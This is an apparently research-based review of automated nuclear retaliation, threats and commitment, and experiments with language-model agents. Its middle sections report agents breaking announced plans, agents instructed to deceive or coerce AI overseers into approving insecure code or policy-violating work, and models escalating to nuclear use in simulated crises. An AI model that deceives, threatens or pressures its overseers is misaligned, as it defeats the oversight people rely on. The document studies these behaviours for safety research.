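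Other evidence may be easier to get. A target might learn from spies or intercepted messages whether the claim is true. It might find the claim more believable if the leader was losing a war or was known to distrust his own generals. A public announcement also puts the leader's reputation at stake, and Schwartz and Horowitz expect that a state caught bluffing would find it harder to make such a claim again. They argue that even a modest probability that the claim is true could make a target consider backing down, but their experiments did not vary how certain respondents could be.

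### False alarms

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites when the system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. He judged it a false alarm. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* explains that he expected a real first strike to be far larger, that he didn't fully trust the satellites, and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

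Petrov probably didn't prevent a nuclear war single-handedly. Podvig describes Soviet forces that planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate, so a warning would have led to the preliminary command, not to a launch. Korobushin remembered it differently and told Hines and colleagues that he had worked towards a system that could launch while the enemy's missiles were still in the air. But he added that the military did not consider an attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, and in Petrov's case the radar showed none. Still, an automatic system that relied on the satellites alone would have mistaken the false alarm for an attack.

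Podvig, citing a book by Yarynich, describes another case in which the missile forces' command centre sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognised the error.

An automated system for coercion would be more prone to such mistakes than Perimeter. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions on its own country's soil, which are much easier to confirm than a distant launch, and it stays off until there is a crisis. The system in the Estonia scenario has to respond to ordinary missiles and aircraft before any nuclear weapon goes off, so it might mistake an exercise for an attack.

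Even a small error rate adds up over time. Suppose the state that values the disputed territory at 30 units switches on such a system, and the system has a 0.1% chance of launching by mistake on any day. Over a month, the chance of an accidental war is about 3%. If war means a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss is about 30, as much as the territory is worth to that state.

Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident could make the target more eager to back down, which would turn an automated threat into a kind of brinkmanship. But this works only if backing down makes an accident less likely, for example because the threatener would then switch the system off. If the system stays on to protect a conquest, the target faces the same danger whether or not it gives in, so fear of an accident gives it no reason to comply.

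### Hacking and loss of control

An automated system can also be hacked. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a hacker could try to set off a nuclear exchange between two of the hacker's enemies, or could disable a country's ability to retaliate. Perimeter follows fixed rules that its designers can inspect. A system based on machine learning would be harder to understand, and there is almost no real data on nuclear war to train it on.

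Keeping a person in the system may not help if that person has learned to trust the machine, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The next officer in Petrov's position might accept the alarm, or have no time to object. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the harm from a nuclear strike would be irreversible.

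When an interviewer asked whether an earthquake might trigger Perimeter, Korobushin replied that the system was not switched on. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis. RAND, the American research institute, lists Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack among three main ways a nuclear war could start inadvertently.

### The argument for an American Dead Hand

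Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needs an automated nuclear retaliation system of its own. As Schwartz and Horowitz recount the argument, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less and less time to respond to an attack. An enemy might hope to destroy the American command system before anyone could order retaliation. If retaliation were automatic, the enemy would have no such hope and would not attack.

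This argument for deterring a nuclear attack doesn't depend on making anyone believe in an irrational threat. It resembles the Soviet reasoning, except that the United States would presumably announce the system. Its weakness is that automation isn't the only way to make retaliation certain. If enough weapons and command posts can survive a first strike, leaders don't need to respond within minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states strengthen the forces that would survive a first strike, both for this reason and because it would reduce the temptation to automate.

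A government can also give people the authority to retaliate. According to Blair, American commanders had such authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, under conditions much like those that trigger Perimeter. He wanted the United States to withdraw this authority because it could also lead to a mistaken launch. But an officer can doubt a warning for reasons that a program's designers did not foresee. Most researchers, including those who see some benefits in automation, think taking people out of the decision carries substantial risk.

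### Pledges of human control

The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France have each made some public commitment to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has not. The three Western powers made theirs in a joint document in 2022. War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* reports that the American and Chinese leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima in November 2024. Schwartz and Horowitz call this an informal understanding.

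*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) found that all five of these states, including Russia, stress the importance of human oversight, but that it is unclear how far they agree on what it means. A state could keep its pledge by employing an officer who always obeys the red light. Podvig worries less about that officer than about earlier steps, where computers already help assess whether an attack is under way.

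*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) describes how American officers could check such an assessment. Duty officers at some command centres saw data directly from certain sensors alongside the analysis from NORAD, the continental air-defence command, and four centres held a conference call if anything indicated a threat. Promising to preserve these independent checks would probably do more to prevent an accident than promising who turns the launch key.

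Perimeter returned to the news in September 2026, when Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to show that Russia had greatly expanded a command bunker in the Urals between 2018 and 2024, with enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. Yesina (2026) repeated the findings the next day in the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* and quoted an American expert who thought Russia was worried about growing American capabilities. Podvig objected that Russia could not have reactivated a system it had never permanently switched off. He saw no sign that the bunker's purpose had changed, and he regards a command system that can survive an attack as a normal part of any nuclear force. Whatever the upgrade was for, Russia's rivals now know about Perimeter, so it can deter them in a way it could not in the 1980s.

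Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding agreement among the nuclear powers not to automate launches, which each country would also write into its own law. They concede that compliance would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. This difficulty matters less for coercion than for defence, because a state that wants to coerce others with an automated system has to tell them about it, which would reveal that it had broken the agreement. A state that kept its system secret, as the Soviet Union did, could break the agreement undetected, but it couldn't use the system to coerce anyone.

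## Experiments on threats and commitments between AI agents

Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed people about their reactions to a machine's threat, while other researchers have observed how AI models deal with one another. In most of these experiments, models could announce or threaten anything without having to follow through. The results mainly concern whether models keep their word and whether other models believe them.

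### Plans, announcements and actions

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds of six well-known games. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, the agents announced their intended actions one after another, and each then chose its real action. Making an announcement did not lower an agent's payoff or bind it to the announced action. The experiment covered 126 combinations of game and group, each run 20 times, and produced about 126,000 observations.

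One of the games is the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. A cheap dish gives 5 units of enjoyment and costs 2, while an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. Each diner comes out 3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. A diner who alone orders the expensive dish comes out 6.8 ahead and leaves the others 1.8 ahead. Each diner therefore gains if the others believe it will order the cheap dish.

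The table shows the share of announcements that agents broke when all five ran on the same model. The brackets show the share of those broken announcements that the agent's private plan already contradicted.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (100%) | 27% (98%) | 98% (100%) |
| A bar that is only fun if under half go | 49% (32%) | 37% (74%) | 99% (100%) |
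| A lake that collapses if overfished | 74% (54%) | 54% (89%) | 10% (28%) |
| One must volunteer or all lose | 29% (4%) | 62% (44%) | 66% (87%) |
| Paying into a shared pool | 26% (92%) | 20% (92%) | 88% (95%) |
| Reward set by the least effort | 15% (76%) | 0% | 25% (75%) |

Overall, in about four in five of the broken announcements, the agent's plan already contradicted what it announced. GPT-5.2 was the clearest exception in the volunteering game, where it usually meant to keep its word and changed course after hearing the others. No model was honest or dishonest in every game, so an agent's record in one kind of encounter is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

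These figures may overstate how readily models deceive. The instructions told agents to maximise their own outcome and asked separately what they would do and what they would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. As Shi and colleagues point out, the plan is also just text the model produced on request and may not reflect what drives its choice.

Breaking an announcement isn't always selfish. In the diner's dilemma, Llama agents mostly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each on average, close to the best the group could do, although they rated one another's trustworthiness at just over 1 out of 5. Honest agents don't always cooperate, either. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements about the shared pool in the first round and 5% in the last, but by then it was announcing that it would contribute almost nothing.

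### When models disagree about what an announcement means

When different models played in the same group, some earned much more than others. In the diner's dilemma, a single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and the others earned 2.62. The Llama agent acted as if announcements were binding, so it ordered the cheap dish when the others announced that they would. The other agents seemed to treat announcements as what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and that nobody enforces.

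The gap appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten. The Llama agent did even worse when it spoke last, because it had heard more announcements that could mislead it. In one exception, two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned 2.85 more than the others. The gap also varied by game, and stayed below 0.40 where the reward depended on the lowest effort by any agent.

Claude and GPT agents interpreted announcements in the same way. At first, about nine in ten of them announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, all of them announced and ordered the expensive dish. As their announcements became credible, their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, but each agent still earned 2.00.

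None of these announcements was a threat, but the same mismatch would matter for threats. Suppose that in the threat game, half of all targets believe every threat and the other half believe none. A threatener that only bluffs gets 4 units from each believer and nothing from the rest, so it averages 2. One that has bound itself must also punish each target that refuses, losing 1 unit each time, so it averages 1.5. Binding gains the threatener nothing here because no target's decision depends on it. But if a threatener has bound itself anyway, expecting to be believed, half of its targets refuse and lose 8 units each.

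A commitment device is therefore of little use to a threatener and dangerous to everyone unless both sides can tell a binding statement from an ordinary one. Instructions defining what an announcement means might help agents from different developers make this distinction, and Shi and colleagues propose testing this.

### Coercing an AI overseer

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, instructed one agent to get its way by persuasion, deception or coercion, and compared the results with runs without that instruction. In three settings, the agent asked an AI overseer to approve something that the overseer had good grounds to reject: a proposal that had to comply with a data-protection policy, code with a security flaw, and a research report that had to follow a registered plan. In a fourth setting, two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users.

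The study covered 18 pairings of models, with 100 runs for each combination of pairing, scenario and method. This produced over 52,000 usable transcripts from these four settings. The influencing models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6. The targets were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 mini.

Coercion had the smallest and least consistent effect. Across the three oversight settings, instructions to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points, instructions to persuade by 19, and instructions to coerce by 6. Instructions to coerce had no detectable effect on the data-protection review, but raised approval by 14 points in the code review and 9 in the report review. In the runs where the agent tried to coerce, approval rose by around 30 points in both of those reviews. Much of the difference between these results and those for all runs arose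 because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the instruction to coerce 95% of the time.

The 30-point figures are probably too high, because the two groups of runs were selected by what the agent did and may differ in other ways. With a method that avoids this problem, the estimated average effect of attempting coercion across the three settings is 6 to 10 points instead of 13 to 15. The agents instructed to coerce also had more chances to succeed, because they could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision.

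In the scheduling talks, coercing agents got their preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% for agents not instructed to pressure the other side. But coercion also led to more impasses, with 44.7% of runs ending without a meeting, and in 7 of the 18 pairings the coercing agent did worse on average. The share of failed talks is an upper bound, since these runs stopped after 8 turns and the others after 12. Talks using persuasion also failed 35% of the time, which suggests that many deals failed because the agent held out for its preferred time, whether or not it had made a threat.

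### Did the threats cause the compliance?

Even where approval rose, it is hard to attribute the increase to the threats. The overseers approved 943 requests after a threat, but in nearly all of these cases the approval was the overseer's first reply or came after the other agent had also argued its case. The arguments often included false claims, which appeared in 42% of the transcripts from agents told to coerce. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no threats in these settings and won approval in 18% of its runs, the same rate as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98% of its runs. Gemini and Grok made threats in nearly every run and won approval less often.

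When overseers approved a request after a threat, none of them gave the threat as a reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have persuaded the overseers, or that the arguments may have let them yield to the threat without appearing to back down, as governments sometimes do. When overseers rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it had not affected their decision.

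Within the simulation, the coercing agent could back its threats with tools that penalized the overseer or exposed a named person to harm, and the overseer received an alert when the agent used them. But the agent could also do nothing after a refusal, like the unbound threatener in the threat game. Smith and colleagues also doubt that anyone would give a supervised agent such leverage over its overseer in a high-stakes setting. Their experiment shows that some overseers can resist pressure, but not how they would respond to a threat that was certain to be carried out.

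### Signals and threats in simulated nuclear crises

Coercion was more central to Project Kahn, a set of simulations in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers (Payne, 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). The 21 games had 329 turns in total. On each turn, both leaders declared what they intended to do and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each saw the other's declaration and action only after the turn.

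GPT-5.2's actions matched its declarations 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its declarations 84% of the time, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went further than it had announced. This fits Leskelä's warning about reputation, because Claude's good record at low stakes was a poor guide to its conduct at high stakes.

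GPT-5.2's record was also misleading because the model behaved differently when it faced a deadline. In games without one, it showed restraint and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons in all eight. In one, it held back for 18 turns and then ordered multiple nuclear strikes, just after its opponent, Gemini, had cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats and predicted a conventional attack.

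The models made 285 conditional threats, and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to carry them out, while Claude made 34 and followed through more reliably. Opponents de-escalated after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's, so following through more reliably seems to have done little to increase immediate compliance. After a model used nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated in only 4 of 28 cases.

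At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though usually against military targets. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Such accidents had a probability of 5% to 15%, so every nuclear threat in the game also carried some risk of accidental escalation.

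Payne also describes a "credibility trap", in which opponents who believe each other's threats escalate faster. The evidence is a game in which two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, crossed the nuclear threshold on the fourth turn and finished on the seventh. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, and they played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Each pair played only one game, so differences between the models explain Claude's faster escalation as well as credibility does.

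The rules of the game encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and the scenarios given to leaders described backing down as disastrous. In about 650 choices, no model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. This makes the simulation a poor test of whether threats can extract concessions, although it shows that models can be very unwilling to concede.

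### Programs that bind for ten rounds

Only one of the four main studies gave models something close to a commitment device. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs that played on their behalf and could read the opposing program's code, as in Tennenholtz's program equilibrium. After submitting a program, a model could not intervene until it had played ten rounds. The model could then read the opposing program's code and write a new program.

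A model can benefit from reading another agent's code only if it understands that code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this understanding with 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked models to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after a tool had replaced every name in the code with random characters. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. The strategies came from a public library and were not written to fool a reader, so a program written to mislead would probably cause more errors.

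The main experiment used Kimi K2 agents instructed to maximise their own payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to deceive where it helped. Each pairing played ten times, with ten successive programs per side. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the other, players collected coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the other player's colour reduced that player's score by 2 points.

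The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only moderately to those trying to exploit them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to calculate which kind of agent would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, the pure payoff-maximisers always took over.

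The agents used the transparency less than theory might suggest. Their first programs often analysed their opponent's code, but later ones mostly reacted to the opponent's past moves. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple rules that cooperated in response to cooperation, which work without reading any code.

These results are mildly encouraging about promises but provide little evidence about threats. Neither game centered on a demand backed by a threat of harm, and the agents could replace their programs after ten rounds. In parallel work on the same idea, Lin and colleagues had language models repeatedly rewrite their programs in response to the opponent's code. They too used tasks where agents gain by coordinating.

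### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied how firmly an agent was bound to its commitments while keeping everything else the same. Schwartz and Horowitz came closest by comparing automated threats with threats under human control, but their respondents were people and the threat was hypothetical. Tests of surrogate goals on language models change what the target of a threat cares about rather than how firmly any agent is bound.

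Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, provide a template for such experiments. They had five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargain against copies of themselves over the price of everyday goods. They varied which side knew the other's limit, and ran 80 trials per model for each version. The better-informed side got between 28% and 42% of the surplus, whereas theory predicts that it will get most of it. This was partly because uninformed agents opened with bolder offers. Since the models departed so far from what theory predicts about information, researchers can't assume that they would follow its predictions about commitment.

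A similar experiment could have two agents divide 100 units over a text channel. Each could pay 1 unit to try to bind itself to a minimum share, and the experimenters' software would then reject any lower offer on its behalf. The experimenters would vary the chance that an attempt succeeds and whether the agents can see each other's attempts. If the agents would otherwise split the surplus equally, Ellingsen and Miettinen's model and its variants predict the following:

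| Version | Predicted share of talks that end in impasse |
|---|---|
| Agents can only talk | None |
| Each attempt succeeds half the time, and neither sees the other's | 25% |
| Each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and neither sees the other's | 81% |
| As above, but one agent sees the result of the other's attempt before deciding | Few or none |

With 80 trials per version, the experimenters could measure each rate to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish these predictions. Another version should tell agents they are bound but not enforce the commitment, to separate the effect of the device from the effect of the word "bound". The experimenters would also need to check that each model understood the device.

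A second task could test threats. In the earlier example where only the target knew how much it could be hurt, the threatener demanded more as its device became more reliable. The task could check whether models do the same, and record both concessions and punishments.

The agents would still be playing for points, and newer models would soon replace them, as they have already replaced most of those in the studies above. Running the test both before and after training could make the results more durable. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit, it bargained better but less honestly, and training both sides together lowered their combined gains. Models without this training might use a binding device as moderately as the students in Jena did. If impasses became common only after training for profit, the danger would come more from how developers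 train agents than from the device itself.

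## Ways to limit the harm from binding threats

People who send an AI agent into negotiations can decide in advance how it will respond to threats, even though they can't control how other developers train their agents. The simplest policy is for the agent never to give in to a threat.

### Never giving in

The payoffs in the threat game show that the outcome depends heavily on when the threatener learns of this policy. The table gives the threatener's payoff first.

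| | Target always gives in | Target never gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener learns the policy before binding itself | +4, −4 | 0, 0 |
| Threatener is already bound | +4, −4 | −1, −8 |

A threatener that learns of the policy in time makes no threat, while one that is already bound does the full damage. Refusing is therefore better than giving in only if more than half of threateners learn of the policy in time. If the threatened damage were 80 units, that share would have to exceed 95%.

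A policy of refusing to give in to threats also makes threateners worse off. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann warns that threateners may therefore have a reason to punish targets that adopt the policy, to discourage others from doing the same.

Ransom policies provide some real-world evidence on whether committing to refuse threats deters them. The United States has officially refused concessions to terrorists holding Americans since 1973, when kidnappers in Khartoum murdered the American ambassador and his deputy. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, recounts that RAND looked for a deterrent effect in the 1970s and found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and later kidnappings. Some kidnappers may not know of the American policy. Some may not believe it, since the United States secretly sold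 arms to Iran in return for help in freeing hostages in Lebanon. Others may not care, because they want publicity or a concession from a different government. According to Jenkins, catching the kidnappers and destroying their groups seems to matter most.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found more support for refusing concessions. They compared three groups of countries that made concessions at different rates. They estimated that terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, and 26% to 57% more over the longer period from 1978.

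But refusal harms people who are already captive. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found that 81% of European Union hostages held by jihadist groups went free, compared with 33% of British hostages and 25% of Americans. It also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens kidnappers took. Those totals are weak evidence about deterrence, though, because they depend on how many people from each country live or travel in dangerous places.

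On the highest estimate, 100 kidnappings under a policy of refusal would become 187 under a policy of concessions. If 75% of hostages are never freed under refusal and 19% under concessions, 75 people are never freed in the first case and about 36 in the second. This comparison is crude because the countries differ in more than their ransom policies. It also ignores that concessions lead to 87 more people being kidnapped and that terrorists use ransoms to fund attacks. Still, it suggests that deterrence has to work very well to make up for the harm to those it fails to protect.

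Some American states have applied the same idea to ransomware. North Carolina forbids public bodies to pay, and an official told The Record there are no exceptions. Like the bank locks that staff could not override, the ban takes the decision away from the victim. Florida passed its own ban a few months later, but it left out schools and universities, StateScoop reported. An attacker who knows both laws has more reason to lock up a school's files in Florida than in North Carolina. The Ransomware Task Force, a group with White House backing, wanted to discourage payments but could not agree whether to prohibit them.

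An AI agent could publish its policy on threats where other software would be sure to read it, so more threateners would know about it. This would not stop a threatener that was already committed to its threat, or one that wanted something other than the payment.

### Punishing only an unreasonable refusal

Agents that make threats can also help prevent clashes. The Effective Altruism Foundation describes "careful commitments", in which an agent binds itself to carry out a threat only if the other side rejects a certain split.

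Suppose two agents both want a prize of 100 units, and each can bind itself to attack unless the other gives up the whole prize. If only one does so, it gets all 100. If neither does, they get 50 each, and if both do, each loses 100. In the equilibrium of this game of Chicken where the agents choose at random, each binds itself one time in three and gets 33.3 units on average. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than that. If each instead binds itself to attack only an opponent that rejects an even split, both accept the split and neither attacks.

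Many other splits would also be better than 33.3 for both. The Foundation suggests using a standard bargaining solution to choose one, but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can lead to different splits, as they did for Kokotajlo's two AIs.

Even agents that use the same solution may disagree about the facts. Suppose both use Nash's solution, which splits the gain from a deal equally. One agent correctly estimates that each would get 33.3 on average without a deal, so it asks for 50. The other thinks it would get 37 and its opponent 33, so it asks for 52. Their demands exceed the total available by 2 units, and each agent loses 100 units as a result. The Foundation acknowledges that a single take-it-or-leave-it split is brittle and suggests that agents commit to a longer procedure, such as taking turns to make offers.

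As in Fearon's account of war, private information can also rule out a peaceful split. The Foundation cites a result by Fey and Ramsay that a settlement must be acceptable to each side even if that side is as strong as it might be. If either side might be strong enough to expect 70 of the 100 units from a war, before subtracting its losses from fighting, a settlement must give each side at least 70 minus those losses. That is possible only if the losses would be at least 20 units for each side.

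Agents also have a reason to misstate their expectations. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that a player in Chicken can claim to expect a win, whatever it really believes, and insist on a deal that reflects that claim.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an added goal that its owner loses nothing by failing to achieve, so it gives a threatener something harmless to threaten. Using one doesn't require the two sides to agree on what is reasonable. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in 2017.

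*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that makes such decisions for him. He instructs it to care as much about Alice burning $100 as he would care about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The payoffs might look like this, if the market is worth $300 to either of them and the advertisements would cost Bob $600:

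| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent leaves the market | +$300 | −$300 |
| The agent refuses and Alice runs the advertisements | −$100 | −$600 |
| The agent refuses and Alice burns $100 | −$100 | $0 |

If the agent gives in to 80% of threats of either kind, Alice gains an average of $220 whether she threatens to advertise or to burn money. Bob loses an average of $360 when she threatens to advertise and $240 when she threatens to burn money. The surrogate goal removes the damage from carried-out threats, but Bob still loses an average of $240 through concessions. Because the surrogate goal doesn't reduce Alice's gains, it gives her no reason to punish Bob for adopting it.

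With these payoffs, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. To give her one, Bob could choose a surrogate that is slightly easier to threaten, or make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But if Alice doesn't know about the surrogate goal or ignores it, the second method will make the agent refuse real threats more often than Bob would like.

Baumann's example is an agent that wants to survive and adopts the goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres don't occur naturally, so the new goal rarely affects what the agent does when nobody is threatening it. A threatener might still threaten both to kill the agent and to create the sphere, to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore suggests making the agent care about the sphere's size, so that a threatener can increase the pressure by threatening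 to create a bigger sphere instead.

The harder problem is keeping the new threat exactly as attractive as the old one. If it is too attractive, the agent will face more extortion, and if it is not attractive enough, threateners will go back to the original target. The right balance might change if advances in mining made platinum cheap, and it may differ from one threatener to another. Baumann adds in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. A surrogate that closely resembles the original, such as burning the same $100, avoids some of these difficulties.

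An agent that truly cares about its surrogate goal may want to protect it with another surrogate goal, and then protect that one too. Each new goal has to be a little more tempting to threaten than the last, so the agent could end up giving away much more than its owner would have. Baumann proposes making the agent value keeping its modified goals, though he doesn't know how best to do this.

### Testing surrogate goals on language models

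In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, published in April 2026, Oesterheld and four co-authors tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. Each of their 101 scenarios had an ordinary threat, a surrogate threat to burn the same amount of money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

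They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on examples to answer both kinds of threat in the same way.
- A three-step method had the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and respond to the translation.
- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned for the translation.

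The three steps took place in separate conversations, so the model that made the final decision was never told that the threat was a surrogate. A model told that its user will come to no harm may be less likely to give in. If Alice expected this, she would threaten to run the advertisements instead.

The researchers asked for 20 responses to each scenario and compared how often a model gave in to surrogate threats with how often it had originally given in to ordinary ones. The two rates were closest with fine-tuning, slightly further apart with the three-step method, and much further apart with the simple prompt.

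The three-step method had the fewest side effects. To measure side effects, the researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning without anyone making a threat. A surrogate goal should not affect these decisions. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when models could reason before answering, and by more than 10 when they could not. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions.

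These models were more than two years old when the paper appeared. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions dated from November 2023, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models might follow the simple prompt well enough to make the other methods unnecessary.

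The default behaviour was partly artificial too. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write longer instructions to get varied and sensible behaviour for comparison. The experiment also had no threatener that could choose between the two threats, so it shows that a model can respond to a surrogate threat as intended, but not that a surrogate goal would lead anyone to make one.

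### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, a term from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each lets an expert representative decide whether to demand the desert and send an army. If both do, there is a war. The countries can instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and send only a leader to make any demand. They also have the representatives treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war, perhaps by paying them accordingly. The table shows what the countries actually get, with Aliceland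 first.

| What the representatives do | With armies | With leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same incentives in both versions, so they should make the same choices. If each demands the desert one time in four, as in the game's random equilibrium, they clash one time in 16, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds, because the new instructions help them whenever the representatives would have clashed and never make things worse. This is the advantage over careful commitments, which require both sides to estimate what would happen without a deal.

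Each country's instruction must depend on the other giving the same one. If Aliceland left its army at home unconditionally, Bobbesia could invade, gaining 5 while Aliceland lost 5.

Simulated conflict works in a similar way. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes agents that bargain as they otherwise would, but honour the outcome of a simulated war if bargaining fails. Powell's lottery over a territory had the same purpose. Agents could also agree to avoid only the worst part of a conflict. In the Center's example, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They keep these demands but agree that if talks fail, both will try to take over without using the device, which gives them a better chance of surviving.

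Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how payments can limit the harm. In their version of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5 and the other gets 1. Both get 3 if they both swerve, and both lose 9 if they crash. The drivers could instead each write down "straight" or "swerve", having bound themselves to swerve in reality and then make payments that give each the payoff for what they wrote. If both write "straight", they get 6 units in total from swerving but must end up with −18, so they owe an outsider the 24 units that a crash would have destroyed. They sell the right to this payment before they play. If each writes "straight" one time in six, as in the equilibrium where both choose at random, the right is worth two thirds of a unit, and each driver gains one third. The scheme needs enforceable payments, drivers who can afford them, and a buyer who can't influence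 what they write.

### When each side would agree

An improvement that leaves everyone better off doesn't help if one side refuses it, perhaps for fear of seeming weak. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied when each agent would accept such an improvement out of self-interest. In their model, as in Tennenholtz's, agents submit programs that read one another's code. A "renegotiation program" behaves exactly as its owner originally planned unless the other program also renegotiates and their original plans would lead to a wasteful outcome. In that case, each program proposes an improvement, and they adopt it if the proposals match.

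Suppose two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second slot is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing. With renegotiation programs, the assistants could still insist at first and then settle on the third slot.

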